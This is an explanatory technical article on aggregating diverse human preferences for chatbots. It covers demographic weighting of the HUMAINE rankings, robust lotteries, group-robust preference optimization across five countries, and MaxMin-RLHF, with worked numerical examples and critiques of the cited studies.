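Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people for HUMAINE through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. They divided participants into 22 overlapping groups, or strata. Six were based on age (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over in each country), eight on ethnicity and eight on politics. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat would belong to three. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so even small populations such as supporters of the UK's Green Party had a substantial sample.

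Participants chose their own topic and talked to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns, with every message going to both. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on reasoning, communication style, adaptiveness and trustworthiness, and finally overall. The study covered 28 models.

A language model flagged one-word answers, repetition and other signs of low effort. Participants had to leave after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of all participants. Because this check measured effort rather than agreement with others, it should be less likely than a consensus filter to exclude honest dissenters.

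All three researchers work for Prolific, whose *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes its participant pool as diverse and representative. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that volunteer leaderboards are inadequate. However, the data are public, and Khalaf and colleagues have reanalyzed them.

### From the panel to the population

Suppose a young Democrat prefers one chatbot to another. Age, politics or neither could explain the choice. To separate these influences, Petrova and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all the comparisons. Each chatbot i has a baseline skill θ_i and an adjustment u for each group. Its skill in the eyes of a particular participant is

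skill of i = θ_i + (u_i,age + u_i,ethnicity + u_i,politics) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three adjustments on roughly the same scale as a single adjustment. If a chatbot's skill exceeds its rival's by η, its chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν reflects how readily people declare ties. Excluding ties, its odds of winning are e^(2η) to 1.

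The model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much the adjustments typically vary between groups. Its prior favors small differences but allows larger ones if the data support them. This pulls each group's estimate toward the baseline, most strongly when the group has supplied few comparisons. The pull keeps the model from fitting noise as if it were a real preference, but it can also understate how unusual a small group's preferences are. Collecting a similar number of comparisons from every stratum reduces that risk.

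The next step is post-stratification, a standard method in opinion polling. Analysts estimate a result for each group in the sample, then average the results, weighting each by the group's share of the population. For HUMAINE, this means replacing each adjustment in the formula with its population-weighted average across groups.

In this example with invented numbers, only age matters. Chatbot M has a baseline skill of 0.50. After scaling, its adjustments are +0.30 for people aged 18–34, zero for those aged 35–54 and −0.30 for those aged 55 and over. Chatbot G has a baseline of 0.46 and adjustments of −0.15, zero and +0.15. Young people choose M in 73% of decisive votes, and older people choose it in 31%.

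| Age mix (18–34 / 35–54 / 55+) | Skill of M | Skill of G | M's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.650 | 0.385 | 63% |
| Balanced panel: a third each | 0.500 | 0.460 | 52% |
| Population: 25% / 35% / 40% | 0.455 | 0.483 | 49% |

M wins comfortably among the volunteers and loses narrowly in the population, although nobody's preferences have changed. Even a balanced panel would pick the wrong winner without the weights.

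### What the panel preferred

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second, followed by a close group that included Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, and two versions of Grok. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The leading models date from 2025, so the ranking no longer shows which available chatbot is best.

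To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank.

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries. Older people also declared ties slightly more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

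Some of this movement is probably noise. In the smallest stratum, each model took part in about 130 comparisons on average, so its win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. When models are nearly tied, this error can move one several places. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* reports that making 10% of the votes on Chatbot Arena random also moved two of three models by five places. But the HUMAINE strata were similar in size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

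Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, the age groups could have ranked the models differently even with identical tastes. The overall rankings do not separate the effect of topic from the effect of taste. This may not matter much to a developer deciding which model to offer older users, since those users would presumably ask about the same topics when using the product.

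Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with the census-weighted panel, and Khalaf and colleagues found that it was also the strongest model on average in LMArena votes from April to July 2025. A model that most groups like will do well under almost any weighting. Weights matter more for models such as Magistral Medium, which a public site with mostly young voters could easily have ranked too high.

### What the weights leave out

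An average ranking, like an average loss, can hide a small group's preferences even when the weights match the census. Suppose two chatbots are equally good for 98% of the population, but one has a skill 1 point lower for the other 2%. That chatbot would win only 12% of the small group's decisive votes, yet its population skill would be just 0.02 lower, and it would still win 49% of decisive votes overall. Such a failure can show up in HUMAINE's separate group results but not in its headline ranking.

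People who belong to an unusual combination of groups are harder to represent. The statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that being over 55 shifts a Black Democrat's preferences as much as a White Republican's. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people declared ties. For the pairs of characteristics they examined, between 7% and 50% of the variation came from combinations that addition would miss. They kept the simpler model partly because they lacked data. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, and almost half of the three-way combinations of age, ethnicity and politics had fewer than 100 observations.

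The weights cover only those three characteristics. Petrova and colleagues suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which proposes census-like quotas for training data, concedes that demographic quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Even within an age group, people who take paid online studies may differ from those who don't. If 60-year-olds on Prolific are unusually comfortable with computers, giving them more weight makes the panel older without making it typical of older people.

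Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights must come from another source, which Petrova and colleagues do not name. Party support can also change much faster than a population's age or ethnic makeup.

People's standards can change even when the panel's makeup does not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting could not fully explain the rise. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Rankings based on which answer people prefer, such as HUMAINE's, should therefore be less affected by this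 drift than scores for whether an answer is acceptable.

The panel also provides no evidence about people outside the US and the UK, and reweighting cannot change that. Using Black British or Asian American participants to represent Nigerians or Indonesians would assume that ethnicity predicts preferences across countries, which HUMAINE did not test.

### A lottery instead of a ranking

Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a lottery that gives each model a probability of being chosen. They start from the maximal lottery, an idea from social choice theory. It sets the probabilities so that no rival model would win more than half of comparisons against a model drawn from the lottery. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%.

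This handles majorities that go in a circle, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent. But it still pools everyone's votes, so it can ignore a minority. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three chatbots and two groups of users. Among English speakers, 80% prefer chatbot 1 to either of the others, and 80% prefer 2 to 3. Among Spanish speakers, 80% prefer 1 to 2, 80% prefer 2 to 3, and 80% prefer 3 to 1.

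A modest change in the group weights can substantially change which chatbot the maximal lottery recommends. If English speakers make up 60% of the population, chatbot 1 beats both chatbot 2 and chatbot 3, the latter by 56% to 44%, so the lottery always picks it. If they make up 45%, chatbot 1 narrowly loses to chatbot 3, and the lottery picks chatbots 1 and 3 about 48% of the time each and chatbot 2 about 5% of the time.

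A robust lottery is designed for uncertain group weights. The developer estimates each group's share of the population and chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1. The method covers every population that could result from moving up to a fraction ρ of the total weight between groups. It finds the lottery that maximizes the lowest win rate against any rival model in any of those populations. If the developer estimates that 60% of the population speaks English and sets ρ to 0.1, the method covers English-speaking shares from 50% to 70%. If ρ is 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery.

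When ρ is 1, all the weight could fall on any one group, so the best guess no longer matters. The method protects whichever group fares worst under the lottery, much as minimax training does for prediction error. In the example, the best lottery picks chatbot 1 two-thirds of the time and chatbot 2 one-third of the time.

| Lottery | Lowest win rate among English speakers | Lowest win rate among Spanish speakers |
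|---|---|---|
| Always chatbot 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Two-thirds chatbot 1, one-third chatbot 2 | 40% | 40% |

Chatbot 2 is included because Spanish speakers prefer it to chatbot 3, which they prefer to chatbot 1. This makes English speakers worse off, because a third of the time they get a chatbot that most of them like less.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on HUMAINE votes for 15 models, grouping participants by ethnicity. They computed the lotteries from 80% of the votes and measured win rates on the rest. As ρ increased, the lotteries spread probability over more models. Win rates rose for the worst-served groups and fell modestly for the best-served ones.

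There is little evidence for the smallest ethnic group, which supplied 1,392 votes, about 280 of them available for testing. The 15 models form 105 pairs, which leaves fewer than three test votes per pair on average. The researchers also analyzed political groups but not age groups, though age divided HUMAINE's participants most and might have shown the largest benefit.

With LMArena votes grouped by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version divided its probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. It also overfitted less, as the gap between win rates on training votes and on new votes fell from about six percentage points to two. But some of the apparent disagreements between languages were based on very few votes. In one of the most striking, Chinese, Polish and Russian users preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4,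 while English users preferred Opus. The data contained only five comparisons of those two models by Chinese users.

Moondra and colleagues suggest publishing several rankings instead. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking predicts it to within a set margin. In their analysis of Arena votes, five rankings covered 96% of votes, while a single global ranking covered 21%. Part of this improvement is automatic, because each vote has to fit only one of the five. If one ranking strongly favored model A and another strongly favored model B, together they would cover every decisive vote between the two models, even if people had voted at random. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had assigned each voter a ranking in advance and tested it on new votes.

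A lottery or a set of rankings is most useful when a developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to. A developer who knows the user's language can do better. In the example with three chatbots, the developer could always give English speakers chatbot 1 and give Spanish speakers each of the three a third of the time. No rival would then win more than half of comparisons in either group.

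## Training for the worst-predicted country

A robust lottery protects the worst-served group by choosing among finished chatbots, but a developer can also pursue that aim while training a single model. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a language model to keep its loss low for whichever group it predicts worst, and test the method on survey answers from five countries.

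They call it group robust preference optimization, or GRPO. Most researchers use that abbreviation for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated method in which a "group" is a set of responses to one prompt. The survey *RLHF* (2025) uses the name "Group-Robust DPO" to distinguish the two.

### From preference data to a policy

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that skips the reward model, in 2023. It starts from the usual objective of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. For a prompt x, the best policy π gives response y the probability

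π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impossible in practice. DPO avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains, apart from the factor β, is

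h = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 1/(1 + exp(−βh)), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose β = 1, and training has made the chosen response three times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected response a third as likely. Then h is log 9, or about 2.2, the predicted probability is 90%, and the loss is 0.105.

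### The worst group as an opponent

Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all records, so each group counts in proportion to the number of records it supplies. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest group loss instead. If L_g is the DPO loss on group g, they look for the policy that achieves

min over policies of (max over weights α of Σ α_g L_g)

The weights α_g cannot be negative and must add up to one. A weighted average of losses is highest when all the weight falls on the largest, so the inner maximum equals the worst-group loss. The sum has the same form as the average loss in data valuation, but an imaginary opponent, rather than the developer, chooses the weights to make the policy's loss as large as possible.

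This approach, called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), predates its use on preference data. "Distributionally robust" means the model should do well under every distribution in some set, here every possible mix of the groups.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and formed six groups from race and income. When trained on the average loss, the network predicted correctly for only 8% of people in its worst-predicted group. Group DRO raised this to 56%.

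The mean of the six accuracies also rose, from 55% to 70%. That mean counts every group equally, although White people with lower incomes made up about 64% of the records and Black people with higher incomes about 1%, so it could have risen even if accuracy across all individuals fell.

### Two steps of the algorithm

The algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues alternates between the opponent and the policy. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats four operations:

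1. Draw a group with probability N_g/N, its share of the N records, and then a record from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × (N/N_g) × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on that record, multiplying the usual step by N/N_g and by the group's new weight.

The factor N/N_g compensates for how rarely a small group is sampled, so over many draws a group's influence on the policy depends on its weight, not its size.

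Suppose a majority supplied 800 of 1,000 records and a minority supplied 200, so the factors are 1.25 and 5. Both weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group drawn | Majority | Minority |
| Loss on the record | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Multiplier for the group's weight | exp(0.1 × 1.25 × 0.3) = 1.038 | exp(0.1 × 5 × 1.2) = 1.822 |
| New weights (majority / minority) | 0.509 / 0.491 | 0.363 / 0.637 |
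| Multiplier for the policy's step | 1.25 × 0.509 = 0.64 | 5 × 0.637 = 3.19 |

The majority's weight rises a little in the first step, even though the model predicts the majority well, because a log loss is never negative. The outcome depends on which weight grows faster. At these losses, over five typical draws (four majority records and one minority record), the exponents add up to 0.15 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, the same one-to-four ratio as the losses. If the minority's loss later falls below the majority's, the weights start to move back.

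The weights also indicate whose data is valuable at each step. An improvement for the minority has a weight of 0.491 after the first step and 0.637 after the second.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. Under their bound, a dataset whose smallest group supplies 1% of the records needs 20 times as many steps as one whose smallest group supplies 20%. The proof assumes a convex loss, which holds when a developer trains only the last layer of a language model. They adapted all the layers in the five-country experiment, so the guarantee does not cover it.

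### Equal size, unequal difficulty

A simpler remedy for imbalance is to weight each record in inverse proportion to its group's size, which Ramesh and colleagues call importance sampling. In the example, each majority record would count 1.25 times and each minority record five times, giving each group half of the total weight.

This corrects only for the number of records each group supplies. If two groups supply 500 records each, every record gets the same factor and the method is identical to ordinary training. If that training leaves the first group with a loss of 0.2 and the second with 0.6, the size correction does nothing to narrow the gap. Under the minimax algorithm, with η at 0.1 and equal starting weights, one draw from each group would move the weights to 0.48 for the first group and 0.52 for the second, and they would keep moving that way while the gap lasted.

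Ramesh and colleagues tested this on 300 artificial comparisons from two groups. In one scenario, the groups were the same size, but one group always compared a response with the most different alternative and the other with the most similar one. A group's preferences are harder to learn from similar responses. Robust training achieved a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training, while the size correction made no difference.

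In a second scenario, where the groups differed only in size (20% and 80%), robust training had a smaller advantage over the size correction. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, robust training clearly beat both alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that it offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in both respects.

Extra weight helps a group only if further training can reduce its loss. Some losses stay high because a group's own members disagree, and reweighting cannot change that.

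### The five-country experiment

GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used the results from five countries to train Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They kept a tenth of the data for testing.

| Country | Records | Share of the data | Test questions (about) |
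|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 23% | 57 |
| Egypt | 570 | 22% | 57 |
| India | 376 | 15% | 38 |
| China | 309 | 12% | 31 |
| Japan | 712 | 28% | 71 |

In each record, the winning response was the country's most popular answer and the losing response was another answer picked at random. The researchers first trained the model to give the most popular answer. They then compared ordinary and robust versions of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss:

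IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, which can make a model overconfident. IPO's loss is instead lowest at a fixed gap. With β at 0.01, as in this experiment, that gap is 50, and a policy identical to the reference model has a loss of 2,500.

The model predicted Groups 2 and 5 worst. The charts don't name the countries, but if the group numbers follow the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries in their paper and slides, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan would then have had the most data and the highest loss. Correcting for size would have cut its share of the training from 28% to 20%, although it needed a larger share.

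Both groups were already behind before preference training began, which the researchers attribute to the original model. Robust training raised the weights of these two groups and lowered those of the other three, but no group's weight reached one half.

The worst-predicted group had lower loss and higher accuracy under robust training than under ordinary IPO, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups narrowed. The charts do not give exact values, but judging by their scales, the worst group's accuracy was roughly 70% to 75% and its loss roughly 1,600 to 2,000 across both methods. Both models ranked most of that group's pairs correctly, but losses of that size correspond to missing the target gap of 50 by about 40 to 45.

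An improvement of a few percentage points is hard to establish with only 71 test questions. At an accuracy of 72%, the standard error is about five points. The researchers averaged over five training runs, but averaging would not remove this error if every run used the same test questions.

The researchers also tuned the two methods separately. They gave the robust version twice the learning rate and lowered that rate when the worst-group loss stopped improving, whereas for ordinary IPO they watched the average loss. Some of the improvement may come from these settings rather than from the group weights. The experiment is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of how much robust training helps.

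### What the country's name changes

Every prompt in the experiment began with "Opinion of people in" and the name of a country. A question put to both Egyptians and Japanese therefore became two prompts, and the model could learn a different answer to each. Training on one country's answers could still make the model worse at predicting another's, because all the countries shared a small model's parameters.

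Minimax training works differently when the prompt leaves the group out. In the earlier example with 900 comparisons for A and 100 for B, average-loss training predicts a 90% preference for A. Minimax training predicts 50%, because the worst-group loss is lowest when both groups have the same loss. Each group's loss is then 0.693, the same as under a model that had learned nothing. The prediction would still be 50% if the minority supplied only 10 comparisons.

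If the model were told which group it was predicting, both losses could fall close to zero. The five-country experiment tests only this easier case, so it cannot show whether a worst-group rule is a good way to choose one answer for people who disagree.

### What the majority gives up

A developer who finds the pure worst-group objective too extreme can mix it with an average. Ramesh and colleagues propose minimizing

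(1 − χ) × Σ μ_g L_g + χ × (worst-group loss)

The developer sets the fixed weights μ_g and a number χ between 0 and 1. The table applies this to the groups that want opposite answers, with μ_g set to 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority.

| χ | Prediction for A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 0.329 | 1.273 | 0.423 |
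| 0.4 | 54% | 0.616 | 0.777 | 0.632 |
| 0.45 or more | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The trade-off is most favorable when χ is low. Raising χ from 0 to 0.2 increases the majority's loss by 0.22 and reduces the minority's by 1.03. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the majority's loss by another 0.29 but reduces the minority's by only another 0.50. Above about 0.44, changing χ has no further effect.

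The fixed weights also affect the prediction. If the developer sets μ at 0.5 for each group, the prediction is 50% even when χ is 0, and each minority record gets nine times the weight of a majority record. Describing that objective as an average would hide this difference in weight.

Ramesh and colleagues found that, as expected, raising χ from 0 to 1 on their artificial data lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss. They leave open how to choose χ. More experiments could measure how much each setting raises the majority's loss, but, as with a welfare function, someone still has to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

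### Labels, small groups and groups within groups

Robust training requires a group label on every record, which rules out datasets that don't link judgments to annotators. Where labels are missing, Ramesh and colleagues suggest clustering the data or consulting experts. Their version of robust training also requires the label when people use the model, because the group is part of the prompt. An assistant can't always know a user's country, and a user may not want it to assume they share their compatriots' opinions.

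A few unusual records can give a small group too much influence. If a group supplies 10 of 1,000 records, its factor N/N_g is 100. With η at 0.01, drawing one mislabeled record with a loss of 2.3 multiplies the group's weight by about ten before renormalization. In a group of 200, the same record would increase the weight by about 12%. Konti and colleagues also warn that group DRO can overweight small, noisy groups.

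In the artificial experiments, robust IPO also overfitted with some features. It reduced the worst-group validation loss, but the response it chose for the worst-off group was further from that group's true optimum than the one ordinary IPO chose. Robust DPO did best by this measure. Ramesh and colleagues could detect the problem because they had set the groups' true preferences themselves. With real people, a developer who checked only the validation loss would have seen an improvement.

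Training for the worst-predicted country does not protect minorities within it. If 55% of Egyptians gave one answer and 45% gave another, the five-country data would record only that the first answer was more common. A model could reach the lowest possible worst-country loss by predicting the majority answer in all five countries while giving no weight to minority answers.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) proposes a method for representing the spread of opinion within a group and tests it on questions from the same survey dataset. On one question, 56% of the group held the most common belief and 8% held another. DPO leaned toward the majority belief, while the new method also produced a response expressing the 8% view. A larger test with two small models used the Jensen–Shannon score, which measures how far two distributions differ. The score was 0.385 with DPO and 0.188 with the new method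 for one model, and 0.352 and 0.068 for the other.

A developer could instead define narrower groups, such as older Egyptian women, if the data identified them. But dividing 2,539 records evenly among 30 groups would leave about 85 in each, including eight or nine for testing. The group with the highest loss would then often be the one whose sample happened to be hardest to predict.

### Allowing for shifts within groups

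Group DRO assumes that each group will behave in use as it did in the training data, and that only the mix of groups might change. Konti and colleagues relaxed this assumption by also training on slightly altered versions of each group's data, chosen to raise the loss. In their income experiment, this increased worst-group accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, applied a similar idea to preference data. Their three-level method prepares a model for three kinds of change:

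- **Groups.** The mix of groups may differ from the training mix by up to a set fraction of the total weight, much as in the robust lottery.
- **Prompts.** Users may word their requests differently. The method represents this by shifting the numerical representation of each prompt slightly in a direction that raises the loss.
- **Preferences.** Up to a fraction ρ of the judgments about any pair may go the other way.

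When the model favors the chosen response, the third change adds ρM to the ordinary loss, where M is βh, the model's lead for that response. This is the worst case because reversing a fraction ε of the judgments raises the expected log loss by εM, and ε can be at most ρ. For any ρ below one half, the total is lowest when M is log((1 − ρ)/ρ). That corresponds to a probability of 99% for the chosen response when ρ is 0.01, and 90% when ρ is 0.1. Ordinary DPO has no such limit. A developer can use ρ to leave room for dissent that the data failed to record, but ρ is the same for every pair within a group, whether or not people disagree about that pair.

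To test the method, Jian and Yang had small language models complete the openings of emotional texts. An emotion classifier chose the preferred completions, mostly by how much fear they expressed and partly by how much anger. An algorithm sorted the records into six clusters, which served as the groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst-predicted cluster, averaged over three runs.

| Test condition | Qwen 0.5B: DPO | Groups only | All three levels | Llama 1B: DPO | Groups only | All three levels |
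|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 77.8% | 77.3% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| New mix of groups | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Reworded prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 82.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| New preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 82.3% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| All three changes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 79.9% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 83.2% |

The full method helped the Qwen model considerably and the Llama model very little. On larger, three-billion-parameter models from the same families, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.3 and 4.7 points across the four changed conditions. Group weighting alone stayed within 1.3 points of DPO and was sometimes worse. On the smaller Qwen model, the prompt component alone reached 80% to 84%, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement there.

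Jian and Yang note that their groups-only version includes group-robust preference optimization as a special case, but they did not fully test it. The training mix ranged from 40% for the largest cluster to 3% for the smallest, and the new mix gave each cluster a sixth. That change requires moving about 32% of the total weight, but the largest shift they tried in tuning was 20%. They also chose the settings by average accuracy on a validation set with the original, uneven mix. This favors settings that help the largest clusters, even when the method is meant to protect the smallest.

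The clusters also differed in their texts but not in their preferences, because the same classifier applied the same rule to all six. The results therefore provide evidence about unfamiliar prompts and shifting data, but little about groups of people who want different things.

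## A minority that prefers concise answers

Worst-group training is hardest when groups want different things from the same prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated such a conflict using movie reviews. The majority, with 80% of the preference data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority, with 20%, preferred short ones. After training on the pooled data, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

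Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group and tunes one policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. This protects the group that benefits least from the model's responses. Ramesh and colleagues protect the group whose preferences are predicted least accurately, which may be a different group.

### What a single reward model learns

Suppose group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons on one pair and chooses A with probability p_g. If a model predicts A with probability q, its average log loss is

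L(q) = −P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q), where P = Σ w_g p_g

The groups affect the loss only through their weighted mixture, P, so the best prediction is P. Any other prediction, q, increases the loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and q, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

In this example with invented numbers, each group picks the review it likes 90% of the time and is indifferent to the quality the other group cares about. The percentages show how often a group picks the first review in each pair.

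| Pair | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long positive or short negative | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Long positive or long negative | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Short positive or long positive | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| Short positive or long negative | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The minority's preference prevails in the third row because the majority doesn't care about length. A single reward model can therefore learn to reward brevity, though more weakly than positivity. In the GPT-2 experiment, the reward for brevity was apparently too weak.

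A Bradley–Terry model gives each review a single score, and no set of scores can match every row. Scores that fit the second and third rows exactly would predict 86% in the fourth, where the mixture is 90%. The mixture is the best prediction for each pair on its own, but the model may have to compromise between pairs.

### From a majority to near certainty

The policy doesn't preserve the proportions that the reward model learned. In terms of the predicted preference P and the penalty strength β, the best policy has

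odds of A against B = starting odds × (P/(1 − P))^(1/β)

The earlier odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 are 9^10 to 1. They assume a 90% preference, a uniform starting policy and a β of 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for RLHF and DPO, and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy returns A, also assuming a uniform starting policy.

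| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

A large improvement in the reward model can therefore make almost no difference to the minority. Suppose new feedback moves the prediction for A from 90% to 60%. The loss on people who choose B falls from 2.303 to 0.916, so data valuation would show a large benefit to them. With β at 0.1, they would still see B less than 2% of the time. If the prediction fell further, to 40%, the policy would return B 98% of the time, and people who choose A would almost never see it.

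The formula describes the best policy under the objective. A real training run may not reach it, and a starting model that strongly favors B can offset some of the effect.

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model and its responses varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, sets the strength of these two effects separately. When the strength for variety is 1, the policy returns responses in proportion to people's preferences, apart from the starting model's influence, but it would also reproduce careless labels in proportion. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, much of it thought to be noise. They found that settings between full proportionality and the usual penalty worked best.

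### How much a group must lose

Chakraborty and colleagues measure a group's loss by its alignment gap. They compare a policy tuned to the group's own reward model with a policy tuned to the pooled one. The gap is the difference in the group's reward, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a group u with a share w_u of the data, their theorem reads

alignment gap ≥ λ/(64 β² L) × ε(1 − w_u)/D²

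- **ε** measures how distinctive the group is. Take its distance from some other group j, then subtract the largest distance between j and any remaining group. The distance is the total variation distance, which for a single pair is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing A.
- **1 − w_u** is everyone else's share of the data, so the bound rises as the group gets smaller.
- **D** is the maximum length of the feature vectors that describe responses.
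- **λ** is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those features. It is near zero if the responses barely vary in some direction.
- **β** is the penalty strength.
- **L** is 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that the policies give to any response.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in the features, and positive values of c and ε. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. With three groups equally far apart, ε is zero and the theorem gives no information, although a shared policy would still fail at least two of them.

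The published proof also leaves out two squares. It squares the distance between reward models but not the bound it substitutes for that distance, and it leaves L unsquared. The corrected bound contains ε²(1 − w_u)² and L², so it is lower. The conclusion that small, distinctive groups tend to lose more still holds.

The size of the gap follows more directly from the formula for the best policy:

alignment gap = β × KL(shared policy ‖ group's own best policy)

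Suppose a majority of 80% chooses A 90% of the time and a minority of 20% chooses B 90% of the time. The combined population then chooses A 74% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a uniform starting policy, the shared policy returns A 99.997% of the time. The minority's gap is about 2.2, nearly the whole difference between its scores for B and A. Yet if the responses are described by a single feature, +½ for A and −½ for B, the published bound is less than a billionth, because amplifying A's share from 74% to 99.997% makes c tiny. The theorem, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, does not show that the loss is large.

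### Finding the groups

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF infers this with a version of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest combined probability to all of that person's choices.
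2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

Several judgments from each person make this much more reliable. Suppose one reward model assigns a probability of 60% to each of a person's choices and another assigns 40%. One comparison favors the first model by only 1.5 to 1, but 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, favor it by about 2,200 to 1.

The method requires data showing which judgments came from the same person. Without that information, very different populations can produce identical data. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second.

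Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives examples in which the rewards are undetermined even when there are only two equally common types of user and both follow the Bradley–Terry model. Richer questions can help, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for collecting preferences among three responses. In the example, asking for the best of the three would immediately distinguish the two populations.

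### Raising the lowest reward

Once it has the reward models, MaxMin-RLHF calculates each group's average reward under the current policy. It picks the group with the lowest average, updates the policy to raise that group's reward, and repeats. It keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The table uses invented rewards to show how this differs from maximizing the average.

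| Review | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Weighted average (80/20) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and positive | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Short and positive | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Short and negative | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

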